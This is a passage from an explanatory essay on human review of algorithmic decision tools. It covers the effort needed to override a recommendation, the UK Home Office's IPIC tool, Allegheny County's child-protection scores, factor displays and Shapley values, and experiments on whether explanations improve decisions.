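Queries can also burden claimants. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that people can find a request for further information unpleasant, and that an investigation can affect them significantly. The woman whose address is confidential may be alarmed if the office keeps asking for it. A claimant who cannot pay her rent on Friday may be no better off with a query than with a refusal. The office therefore needs a deadline for its reply and a rule for what happens if the claimant does not respond. If the system automatically refuses claims when there is no response,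 some queries will only delay a refusal.

Offices can also limit the use of a third answer without removing it. After June 2017, the immigration tool could still refer cases to a supervisor but did so far less often. By contrast, the child-protection teams in the western US county seemed to use their middle option, the informal assessment.

The benefits office could test the idea by showing assessors the two extra buttons on a random half of flagged claims. Experienced colleagues would later work out the correct payment for every claim, without knowing which screen the assessor had used. The office could then compare how many claimants received the right amount, how long they waited, and how much staff time each claim took, including calls and appeals. To measure consistency, it would have two assessors handle the same claims and compare the final payments. Comparing their first clicks would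 understate consistency with the extra buttons, because one assessor might phone the claimant while the other corrects the figure from the lease, and both would pay her €260.

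## When disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

Even if a screen offers every answer the assessor needs, some answers may take more effort to give than others. Suppose the benefits tool recommends refusing all 100 flagged claims. The assessor can accept a recommendation with one click, but to reject it and pay the claim he has to write an explanation. He learns nothing about the claimant from the extra work, but wanting to avoid it may lead him to refuse her the money she needs for rent.

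### How effort changes a decision

Let q be the probability, in the assessor's view, that a recommendation is wrong. If he accepts it, his expected loss is q·v, where v is the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation. If he rejects it, his expected loss is (1 − q)·w, where w is the loss from rejecting a right one, and he also bears c, the extra effort of rejecting. He therefore rejects the recommendation when

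q·v > (1 − q)·w + c

which is the same as q > (w + c) / (v + w).

With v = w = 10 and no extra effort, the threshold is 10/20, or 0.5, so he rejects any recommendation that he thinks is more likely wrong than right. If disagreeing takes extra effort of c = 4, the threshold rises to 14/20, or 0.7. He then follows a recommendation to refuse a claim even if he thinks the refusal is 60% likely to be a mistake.

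| Extra effort of rejecting (c) | Threshold if v = w = 10 | Threshold if v = w = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 52% |
| 10 | 100% | 55% |

The losses in this model are those the assessor feels. A claimant who loses a month's rent is just as badly off whoever handles her file, but an assessor who will never hear from her may feel a loss of 10 where a more anxious colleague feels 100. The explanation box will then affect his decisions much more than his colleague's. In the bottom row, he accepts the recommendation even when he is certain that it is wrong, so he has no reason to open the file.

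Suppose he reads the 100 flagged claims and thinks half of them each have a 90% chance of being valid and the other half a 60% chance. If his estimates are accurate, 45 claims in the first half and 30 in the second are valid. When paying a claim takes no extra effort, he pays all 100, including the 25 invalid ones. With the explanation box (c = 4), he pays only the first half, which prevents 20 wrong payments but causes 30 wrong refusals.

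The box could help if he were too quick to reject recommendations. If only 20 of the second 50 claims were sound, the box would prevent 30 wrong payments and cause 20 wrong refusals. Writing an explanation might also change q, because he may notice while writing that his reason is weak.

### Accepting and rejecting at the Home Office

The UK's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to select people for immigration enforcement. IPIC applies fixed rules to case records, without machine learning, and recommends a next step for each person, such as preparing their removal. In October 2024, after a long freedom of information dispute, the Home Office released redacted training manuals to the campaign group Privacy International. The group's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) describes their contents.

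Caseworkers using the Home Office's IPIC system have to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation, but not for accepting one. In the version for removals, they choose the reason from a menu and also have to update other Home Office systems so that IPIC does not recommend the person again. Most versions let them put a case on hold, but they have to give a reason for that too.

A caseworker might be able to reject a recommendation from the menu in a few seconds without writing anything. The one option the Home Office didn't black out is "reason not listed", which has an optional text box. Updating the other systems probably takes longer. If a caseworker has two minutes per file and the update takes another two, each rejection uses up the time for one more case.

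Caseworkers using several versions also have five days to change an accepted recommendation and 20 days to change a rejected one. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) lists this difference and the one-sided demand for reasons among the "design nudges" that discourage proper scrutiny. The time limits make it easier to turn a rejection into an acceptance than the reverse. But they could also lead an unsure caseworker to reject a recommendation at first, because that leaves more time to change the decision.

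Accepting a recommendation can also create work later. One version of the Home Office's IPIC tool recommends people on immigration bail for digital reporting, and a caseworker who accepts then has to set up the reporting. The Home Office says more generally that accepting a recommendation in IPIC doesn't carry it out, and that staff still have to enter the action in the main casework systems. Finding c would require timing the whole task for both accepting and rejecting. The manuals show only that rejecting requires more justification on the IPIC screen.

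Social pressure may also make disagreeing harder. One version of the tool refers people to other public bodies, such as the health service. Under its manual, managers should alert the team behind the rules if "too many cases have been rejected". This is a sensible way to find a faulty rule, but a caseworker might conclude that rejecting many recommendations looks bad. The Home Office says there are no targets for either answer and that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations.

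It can be hard to tell which answer takes less work, as a second Home Office tool shows. The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office says it stopped using in August 2023, helped caseworkers review the GPS ankle tags of people on immigration bail. If a caseworker answered "no" to a question about whether the person was vulnerable, that part of the form ended. If he answered "yes", he had to complete another screen about the evidence, and he needed a senior official's authority to recommend a handheld tracker on grounds of vulnerability. But the form then skipped the questions about whether the person had broken the bail conditions.

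### The complaint about IPIC

The Home Office presents IPIC as a way to organise casework and direct cases to the right team. In a November 2024 freedom of information ruling, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes the Home Office as saying that IPIC "provides recommendations only" and involves no automated decision-making or profiling. According to Privacy International, the ICO accepted this description, although the Home Office's own data protection assessment says that IPIC does involve profiling. The ruling was about which documents the Home Office had to release, so it did not settle whether IPIC complies with data protection law.

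Privacy International complained to the ICO about both tools on 18 August 2025. It argues, among other things, that human review may be so limited that some decisions legally count as solely automated. It wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using the tools, or at least to make them comply with the law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the ICO is looking into the claims. As of August 2026, Privacy International's page on the complaint reported no outcome.

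The Home Office's reply that staff make the decision does not address the effort of disagreeing. A caseworker who is free to reject a recommendation can still accept some that he doubts because rejecting them takes extra steps. The manuals cannot show how often this happens. Finding out would require comparing how caseworkers decide with and without those steps.

### Supervisor approval in Allegheny County

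Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made some overrides even harder. In August 2016, its child-abuse hotline began showing staff a score from 1 to 20 for each report. The score was the higher of two predictions for the child at greatest risk, one about removal from home and one about further reports. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", though staff could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approved.

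A software fault then made it possible to study how staff responded to wrong scores, a test nobody would have been allowed to run on purpose. Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so the screen sometimes showed a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores with corrected data and compared them with what staff had seen and decided. Their analysis covers 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 and excludes those on which staff had no choice.

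Staff needed approval to leave a report labelled mandatory uninvestigated, but they still did so for 34% of these reports. The share was higher, at 43%, among reports that had the label only because of the fault.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. The findings supported these choices, as the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Scores that were too high made a clear difference only in the top range.

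That asymmetry makes sense if staff fear missing a child in danger more than they fear an unnecessary visit. Judges may weigh the two mistakes differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

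The Allegheny staff may not have realised that a score was wrong. They heard the call and could open the original records, which still contained the information that the tool had misread. A worker might have decided to investigate based on the call and records, paying little attention to the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that this access to the records mattered, and so did having learned the job before the tool existed. Newer staff might have less practice in reading the records themselves.

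The study is reassuring about trained staff with good information, but it doesn't measure the effect of the approval rule. Among reports that would get the mandatory label with correct data, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. Some of the increase may have come from the high score itself, some from the word "mandatory", and some from the trouble of finding a supervisor. Comparing reports with removal scores of 17 and 18 would remove most of the difference in risk, but it couldn't separate the effect of the label from that of the approval rule, because both change between those scores.

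The corrected score is still only the tool's prediction and does not show which children were in danger, so a worker who went against a correctly calculated label may also have been right. The total share of reports investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many as its staff can handle.

#### Racial disparities in Allegheny

Overrides can widen racial disparities if staff make exceptions more readily for one group. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They found no comparable pattern in Allegheny. After Allegheny introduced its tool, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among reports that the tool would have labelled mandatory with correct data, the investigation rate rose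 for both groups, slightly more for white children.

De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that the tool did not significantly reduce or worsen disparities. They also found that investigation rates for those high-scoring reports did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. Neither result shows that the scores were fair. The tool relies partly on families' earlier contact with public services, so a family that has asked for help may have a longer record, and therefore a higher score, than an equally troubled family that has not. Staff could apply the scores the same way to both families and still investigate the first more often.

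### An experiment with required corrections

The Allegheny study cannot separate the effect of effort from the effects of the other things that changed, but an online experiment can. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowd workers in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI system, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

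Half of the participants only had to click "incorrect" to reject a figure. The other half also had to enter the correct figure. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which contained a wrong figure.

Participants who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. The effort model predicts both changes, because a higher threshold for rejecting a figure reduces good and bad rejections alike. Beck and colleagues stress in their summary that the requirement made people more likely to accept mistakes, but accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. A regression that accounted for participants' characteristics found no difference.

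The same result might do more harm elsewhere. In the experiment, 57% of the figures were wrong, whereas in the benefits office 75 of the 100 recommendations to refuse are wrong. The more recommendations are wrong, the more an office loses by missing errors and the less it gains by rejecting fewer correct ones. The two kinds of mistake also counted equally in the experiment, but they seldom do when the decision is about someone's rent.

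Having to enter the right figure also differs from having to write a reason, because it could prevent false rejections. A participant who looked for the right figure and found the AI's figure again would learn that the AI had been correct. A menu marked "why do you want to reject this case" gives a caseworker no new evidence. An assessor who has to enter the corrected rent before he can pay a claim is therefore closer to the participants' position than one who has to justify himself in a text box.

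Participants caught 82% of the errors where a digit was wrong but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules, so much of their difficulty had nothing to do with effort. Offering half of them a chance to win a bonus made no clear difference. In the model, a reward for accuracy should make the extra effort matter less, but the bonus was only £0.75 for the top 10%, or 7.5 pence on average, and may have been too small to test this.

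People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI. Those who viewed it more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate, while sceptics wrongly rejected more of the correct figures. Sceptics may also have differed in other ways that affected their performance, such as how carefully they worked.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the figure is right and a different group correct the rejected ones. In the benefits office, an assessor could mark a recommendation as wrong and pass the file to a colleague to correct. This would save the assessor work, but the colleague would have to read the file again, and the claimant might wait longer. Assessors might also reject recommendations carelessly, since someone else would have to correct them.

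The participants were paid crowd workers checking numbers with definite answers, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if they had to document each rejection of an AI recommendation. Professionals might accept more effort because they care about the person affected, or less because they have hundreds of files to finish.

### What a low override rate can mean

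Two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 50, so both report an override rate of 5%. In the first office, 50 of the recommendations were wrong and the assessors caught them all. In the second, 300 were wrong and the assessors caught only 50.

Even if managers know that the second office accepted 250 wrong recommendations, they cannot tell why. The cause may be automation bias, or the assessors may have noticed most of the errors and decided that overriding them was not worth the paperwork. Training about automation bias might help in the first case but would be largely wasted in the second, where the office should make overrides easier.

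Officers released only 3% of the people whom the US immigration tool recommended detaining. That could be because they obeyed the tool blindly, because its recommendations were good, or because managers wanted nearly everyone detained. Hausman's evidence was more informative because the recommendations changed overnight and officers mostly followed the new ones. The software fault in Allegheny allowed a similar test, and staff there turned out to depend much less on the displayed score.

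An office can check accepted recommendations without waiting for a fault. It can ask experienced colleagues to decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The sample has to include cases where assessors accepted the recommendation, because the errors they failed to catch are among them.

IPIC has a weaker form of this check. In the version that refers people to other public bodies, managers sample both accepted and rejected cases and click "approve case decisions" if they find them all correct. A manager who sees the caseworker's answer first may be inclined to agree with it. According to a 2021 inspection report quoted by Privacy International, the unit responsible for these referrals also sampled 100 cases a month to check the rules. If 2% of the referrals were mistaken, a sample of 100 would contain two mistakes on average, but about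 13% of samples would contain none.

### Who should have to give reasons

There are good arguments for making assessors explain an override. Having to write down a reason makes it harder for an assessor to pay only the claimants he likes. Written reasons also help the people who maintain the tool to find faults. IPIC's manuals say that the reasons for rejection help "in identifying issues in the business rules and/or data". For example, ten rejections that all mention an outdated address could reveal a fault that no single caseworker would recognise. Overrides without written reasons are also hard to audit, as the inspector general found with releases by US immigration officers.

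Most of these arguments also apply to acceptances. An assessor can accept recommendations against people he dislikes, and a claimant he refuses needs an explanation at least as much as one he pays. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability to other people reduced automation bias. If an office's main concern is over-reliance, asking for reasons only when assessors disagree applies that pressure to the wrong decisions.

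One remedy is to require a reason for every decision, which brings c close to zero. But if each one takes five minutes to write, assessors will spend more than eight hours writing explanations for 100 claims, and they may start to paste in standard phrases, as some visa officers in Croydon did.

A quicker option is to ask for reasons on a random tenth of all decisions, whether the assessor accepted or rejected the recommendation. That would take about 50 minutes per 100 claims. The request should appear only after he has answered, and the system should record his first answer. Otherwise, he could avoid the work by switching to the other button. The office would get reasons for both kinds of decision, but it would lose most of the explanations for overrides, including some that might have exposed a faulty rule. A short menu for every override, with no compulsory text, would preserve some of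 that information and take little time.

The office could also base the duty to explain on the harm a decision causes. Assessors would have to explain every refusal, whether or not the tool had recommended it, but could pay a claim without explanation. An assessor who disagreed with a recommendation to refuse would have less to write than one who agreed. He might pay a few more claims that should be refused to avoid writing an explanation, so the office would have to decide whether those errors are more acceptable than wrongful refusals.

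## Showing the factors behind a score

An assessor can justify a decision more easily if he knows what produced the score. A factor display lists on screen which inputs raised or lowered it. In the benefits office, the display might show that a claimant's irregular income and recent move raised her risk score, while her long clean record lowered it. The list could help the assessor find a mistake in the data, such as a move that never happened. But it could also make a wrong score more convincing, because the listed reasons make the score look better supported.

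### How the factors add up

The simplest models add up a contribution from each factor. They add log-odds rather than percentages, because enough risky factors would push a total of percentages above 100%. If p is the probability that a claim is wrong, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053, and log-odds of −2.94.

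Suppose that a baseline claim has a 5% risk. Irregular income adds 1.20 to the log-odds, a recent move adds 0.90, and a long clean record subtracts 0.25:

log-odds = −2.94 + 1.20 + 0.90 − 0.25 = −1.09

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.09) ≈ 0.25

| Factor | Contribution in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline claim | −2.94 | | 5% |
| Irregular income | +1.20 | 3.32 | 15% |
| Recent move | +0.90 | 2.46 | 30% |
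| Long clean record | −0.25 | 0.78 | 25% |

The weights usually come from logistic regression, which finds the values that best fit the outcomes of past cases. A weight of 1.20 for irregular income means that past claims with irregular income had about 3.3 times the odds of being wrong, compared with otherwise similar claims without it.

Many real tools come close to simply adding up factors. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review risk assessment in criminal justice and conclude that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods, not machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, has nine factors, and its designers appear to have rounded the multipliers from a logistic regression to whole numbers. The maker of COMPAS, another American tool, publishes little about how it works, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest a roughly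 additive formula. An accurate factor display is easy to produce for tools like these because it only has to list the terms of the sum.

Few assessors would know what to do with "+1.20", so a designer may want to convert it to percentage points. The result then depends on the order in which the factors are added. Irregular income raises the risk by 10 points if it comes first (from 5% to 15%) but by 16 points if it comes last (from 9% to 25%), and both figures are equally correct.

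### Shapley values

The same difficulty arises with models in which factors interact. Suppose a model gives a claimant with a steady salary and no recent move a 5% risk. The risk is 10% with irregular income alone, 7% with a recent move alone, and 25% with both. Neither factor has a fixed weight, because what each one adds depends on whether the other is present. A recent move, for example, adds 2 percentage points for a claimant with a steady salary but 15 for one with irregular income.

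Shapley values deal with this by averaging over all possible orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Irregular income adds 5 points if it enters first and 18 if it enters second, an average of 11.5. The move adds 2 points if it enters first and 15 if it enters second, an average of 8.5. The two averages add up to the full 20 points between 5% and 25%.

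With n factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other factors. Here v(S) is the model's average prediction when it has the claimant's own values for the factors in S and values from other claims for the rest. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i, and the second is what i then adds. A model with 20 factors has 524,288 such sets for each factor, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts that suit the model.

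A Shapley value doesn't measure how far the score would fall if the listed fact were false. In the example, irregular income has a value of 11.5 points, but if the claimant's income is actually regular, her risk score falls from 25% to 7%, a drop of 18 points. An assessor who suspects a mistake in the data therefore needs a recalculated score more than a precise Shapley value.

The values also depend on which other claims the software uses for comparison. A self-employed woman's irregular income may account for much of her score when the software compares her with all claimants, but almost none of it when the software compares her with other self-employed people, because most of them have irregular incomes too. Both lists could be correct, but the first could lead an assessor to think something was unusual about her.

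### Why a factor is neither a cause nor evidence of guilt

The medical article *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. One strong predictor was a visit from a priest. Priests visit patients who are already dying, so preventing the visits would not save lives. According to the article, the predictions could also go wrong if the pattern of religious visits changed.

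Few doctors would misread that factor, but others are less obvious. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on decision support in medicine, warns that clinicians may assume a listed factor is a cause when the model has only found a correlation. Some of these correlations may be accidents of the data. In the benefits office, irregular income may be correlated with errors because the form asks people to estimate next year's earnings, which is hard without a steady wage. A recent move may partly stand in for being young. If the office retrained the model with age as an input, it might give the move less weight, even though nothing about the claimants had changed.

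A factor can raise the score even when it reflects something good. A call screener in Allegheny County gave the example of a parent in contact with mental health services. The screener believed the county's tool treated such contact as a sign of risk, but thought a parent who was keeping up with medical care was not necessarily doing anything bad.

A risk factor is not evidence of fraud. If irregular income is the only risk factor, 15 out of 100 such claims are wrong, and some of those are probably honest mistakes. The assessor can check the claimant's payslips to confirm that her income varies, but this only shows that the score used correct data, not that her claim is wrong.

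He might still treat her irregular income as new evidence, although the score of 25% already includes it. If he sees it on the screen, finds it in the file and multiplies the odds by 3.32 a second time, he arrives at 53%. He would then think a claim that is probably sound is probably wrong.

### Scores without reasons in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a risk model selected applications for manual review. According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials reviewing them received no information about why an application had a high score. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so an official could not tell whether a family had been flagged for an implausible number of childcare hours or for not being Dutch.

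A line reading "not a Dutch national: raises risk" would have shown every reviewer that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Some might have objected, or at least ignored that part of the score. But an official who already distrusted foreign applicants might have taken the line as support for his view.

Showing reasons on the screen would also have left other causes of the scandal in place. The tax administration made many parents repay their whole benefit over small errors, and an official who knew exactly why the model had selected a family could still have applied that rule. Seeing the reasons would have given staff one more chance to notice the discrimination, but it is impossible to say how many would have noticed it.

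### What child-protection staff wanted to know

The Allegheny tool showed its score on a coloured bar, without the factors behind it. In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), 12 call screeners and supervisors who used the tool discussed ten ideas for changing it, seven of which had sketches. Staff had received little information about how the model worked, and some had tested it themselves to see how it behaved.

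One sketch listed the factors that had influenced the score alongside others the tool could not take into account. Six of the eight people who saw it found it helpful. One supervisor thought it would help her justify disagreeing with a score, because she could point to a factor that didn't matter in that case. Another sketch appeared when the worker's assessment differed from the score, and suggested factors the worker might have missed. Six of the seven people who saw it found it at least somewhat helpful.

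Staff also wanted to know how much each factor counted. One supervisor asked how much weight the tool gave to a family receiving public assistance, compared with one earning over $100,000. Staff had already read the family's records before they opened the score, so one call screener wanted the display to focus on unusual factors that had raised or lowered the score.

All seven people who discussed the second sketch said its usefulness would depend on the detail behind each factor. One example factor was how many times a mother had been reported before. A call screener responded, "This is the mother's fourth referral. What is in the report?" All four referrals might concern the same incident, or come from neighbours who kept reporting each other, so an accurate count could still give a false impression of the family.

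A factor display can't fix a model that predicts the wrong thing. The Allegheny tool estimated how likely a child was to go into care within two years, but staff were mainly concerned with whether the child was safe now. All five people asked about this agreed that the tool was predicting a different kind of risk from the one they were assessing. Even a complete and correct list of factors would have explained only the two-year estimate.

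Zytek and colleagues' Sibyl project addressed the same problem by designing a factor display for child welfare staff. Kawakami and colleagues describe it as a dashboard that helps social workers understand how a tool arrives at its predictions. They say their own study extends this work to other kinds of information and other roles for the tool. For example, all eight people asked about it liked the idea of adding or removing factors and seeing the score change. Some wanted to remove relatives whom the rules required them to include but who had died or no longer played a part in the child's life.

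The participants were experienced staff talking about their own work, so their views are a good guide to what information they lacked. But they were judging sketches, some with invented cases, and weren't making decisions. The court professionals in Pennsylvania also wanted to see the points for every factor, yet the points had no detectable effect on their estimates.

### A small average effect

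Many experiments have compared people who receive a prediction with people who receive the same prediction and an explanation. Haag (2026) combined 33 such studies in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). In all of them, participants chose from a fixed set of answers, and researchers measured the share they got right.

Predictions with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support, based on about 4,600 participants. But nearly all of this improvement seems to have come from the predictions. When the comparison group also saw the prediction, the explanation improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.16, based on about 7,700 participants. If assessors' accuracy typically varied by ten percentage points, the gain from explanations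 would be roughly one more correct decision in every 110 files.

Even this may be too optimistic. The effect was 0.05 in the studies with the most reliable methods, which could easily have been due to chance, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk of bias. Explanations that list or highlight factors had an effect of 0.11, while those that show similar cases or describe what would have to change for a different prediction had no detectable effect. But the differences between these types could be due to chance, so the results don't justify preferring factor lists.

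A small average effect can hide large changes in how people use a tool. Suppose a tool is right about 80 of 100 files. Without reasons, assessors follow it on 64 of those 80 and on 10 of the 20 where it is wrong, so they get 74 decisions right. With reasons, they follow it on 72 of the 80 and on 18 of the 20. They again get 74 right, so their average accuracy is the same, even though they follow the tool much more often and accept almost twice as many wrong recommendations.

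To detect such a change, a study has to separate the cases where the tool was right from those where it was wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found only 22 studies whose measures of reliance met their criteria. The changes researchers tried, including explanations, improved reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices.

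Explanations seem to raise people's confidence more reliably than they improve their judgement. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people read answers from a language model. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, but no better at telling which were correct. A designer who adds factors to make a display look thorough might run into the same problem, though three lines on a benefits screen are quite different from a long text from a language model.

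Results were more encouraging in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, where experts could either make predictions in their own field or hand each task to an AI system. Those who first received an explanation of the system's overall logic became better at judging when they could do the task themselves, and delegated more often and more effectively. This explanation came before the work started and covered the whole model, so it resembles training more than a list of factors beside each score. A similar explanation might have helped the caseworkers in Douglas County who wrongly believed that parents' criminal records raised the score.

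### Explanations of bias

Showing assessors that a model might be biased could encourage them to correct for the bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 online volunteers who decided whether to grant parole. The researchers took real criminal records from Florida and assigned a copy of each to Black men, Black women, white men and white women, so every group had the same records. Any difference in how a participant treated the groups would then come from the participant or the AI.

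Each participant made decisions alone, with an AI system's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a graphic showing how ethnically biased the system was. Their decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the graphic than when they worked alone, but that comparison also includes the effect of the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced. The improvement over recommendations without the graphic was only marginal.

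The study generated its bias figures at random and presented half of the systems as highly biased. Any benefit of the graphic therefore probably came from reminding participants to think about bias, rather than from teaching them about the faults of a real model. Such a reminder would be useful, but it can wear off if an assessor sees it on every file for a year. The study was also small, and its volunteers had no experience of parole.

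Older work suggests that people judge an explanation by how it looks. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to work out someone's occupation from a short biography, with help from an AI recommendation. The explanations highlighted the words that had influenced the recommendation. Some highlighted words related to the job, and others highlighted words that revealed the person's gender.

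In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. But these overrides were no more accurate than the others. When the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job, people tended to follow the recommendation, including when its error matched a gender stereotype. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that such explanations do not reliably make decisions fairer.

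An office that uses factor displays to detect discrimination may miss it. Most offices would not include nationality in a model today, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that seemingly harmless inputs such as postcode or age can be correlated with ethnicity. A list that reads "recent move, irregular income" looks neutral, and an assessor who sees it may stop worrying about discrimination even if the model scores migrants too high. The assessor can't discover that from a single file, so the office would have to compare error rates across groups.

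The experiments also differ in what they hold constant. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) examines a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, the tool that Catalonia's justice department uses to estimate the risk of violent reoffending. All participants saw the factors the tool uses and predicted whether people leaving prison would return. Some also saw the tool's prediction. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding a score to the factors. It can't measure the effect of adding the factors to a score, because no group saw only the score.

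### Doctors and a deliberately biased model

The best-known experiment with professionals is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

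Each clinician first judged two patients without help. They then judged six with predictions from a model, three from a standard version and three from a version the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray image. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how much the predictions changed this accuracy, in percentage points.

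| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did a lot of damage, and the explanations didn't clearly reduce it. The difference between the two groups was 2.3 points, with an uncertainty range of −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations might have made the damage slightly worse or undone more than half of it, so nobody could count on them as a safeguard.

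This failure occurred even though the explanations revealed the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician had to recognise that the highlighted area had nothing to do with the lungs, guess that the model was reacting to old age, and decide to ignore the prediction. A line of text such as "aged over 80: raises the probability of pneumonia" would have made the problem easier to understand, although some clinicians might have found age a plausible reason.

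Other medical studies have had mixed results. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. When the screen highlighted the areas behind the model's prediction, the radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than when they saw only the prediction, and better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors were not significantly more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when it came with an explanation. Several participants said the listed factors made no physiological sense to them.

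The two X-ray experiments may have had different results because of what the clinicians could verify. A radiologist who sees a highlighted spot can look at it and judge whether there is a lesion. The clinicians in the earlier study were mostly generalists, and the highlighted area didn't settle which disease the patient had. The studies also differed in many other ways, including the task and the kind of model error, so this explanation is only plausible.

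### Whether the assessor can check the fact

Showing the factors behind a score helps an assessor spot a wrong score only if he can find out whether those factors are false or irrelevant. Otherwise he can only judge whether they sound plausible. The factors behind a wrong score often do, because they are usually true and the model listed them for their association with errors in many other claims.

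Evidence from other uses of AI supports this. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. Links to sources worked better, leading people to accept more correct suggestions and fewer incorrect ones. Unlike a fluent explanation, a link lets people check whether the source supports the suggestion.

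The effort of checking also matters. The same paper describes research showing that people engage with explanations selectively, depending on how hard the task seems and how much they expect to gain. An assessor with two minutes per file may glance at the list, decide it looks reasonable and refuse the claim.

Suppose the benefits tool recommends refusing 100 claims, of which 75 are valid. Without seeing reasons, the assessor recognises 40 of the valid claims and pays them, but refuses the other 35. If he saw a list of factors, he would refuse ten of the 40 as well, because the reasons seem convincing. But for 20 of the 35, the list includes a false fact, and he would pay the claim if he discovered the error.

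| Situation | Sound claims paid |
|---|---|
| No factor list | 40 |
| Factor list, no facts checked | 30 |
| Factor list, half of the false facts found | 40 |
| Factor list, all false facts found | 50 |

The same display therefore helps in an office that gives assessors time and access to the records, and does harm in one that doesn't. The numbers are invented, and no field study has measured them. But the pattern fits the software fault in Allegheny, where staff who could open the original records handled wrong scores fairly well even though the screen listed no factors. A list might have saved those staff some searching, but assessors who saw only the list would have had no way to discover that the tool had misread a record.

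Some factors are much easier to check than others. The assessor can check "recent move" against the lease or by phoning the claimant. "Fourth referral" is easy to confirm, but he has to read the earlier reports to find out whether it matters. A factor such as "unusual pattern of contact with agencies" may be impossible to check, because he doesn't know what pattern the model found or what a usual one would be. He also can't check the weights, because nobody can tell from one file whether a recent move should add 0.90 or 0.30.

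A factor that seems wrong may still be right. The doctors who found the listed factors implausible might have noticed a fault in the model or rejected a real pattern they didn't know about. If assessors only accept reasons they would have thought of themselves, the display mostly confirms what they already believe.

### Making the list easier to check

A display can make each factor quicker to check by linking it to its source. Next to "recent move", the screen could show the date, the register it came from and a link to the entry. Next to "fourth referral", it could link to the four reports. The Allegheny call screener wanted to know what was in those reports.

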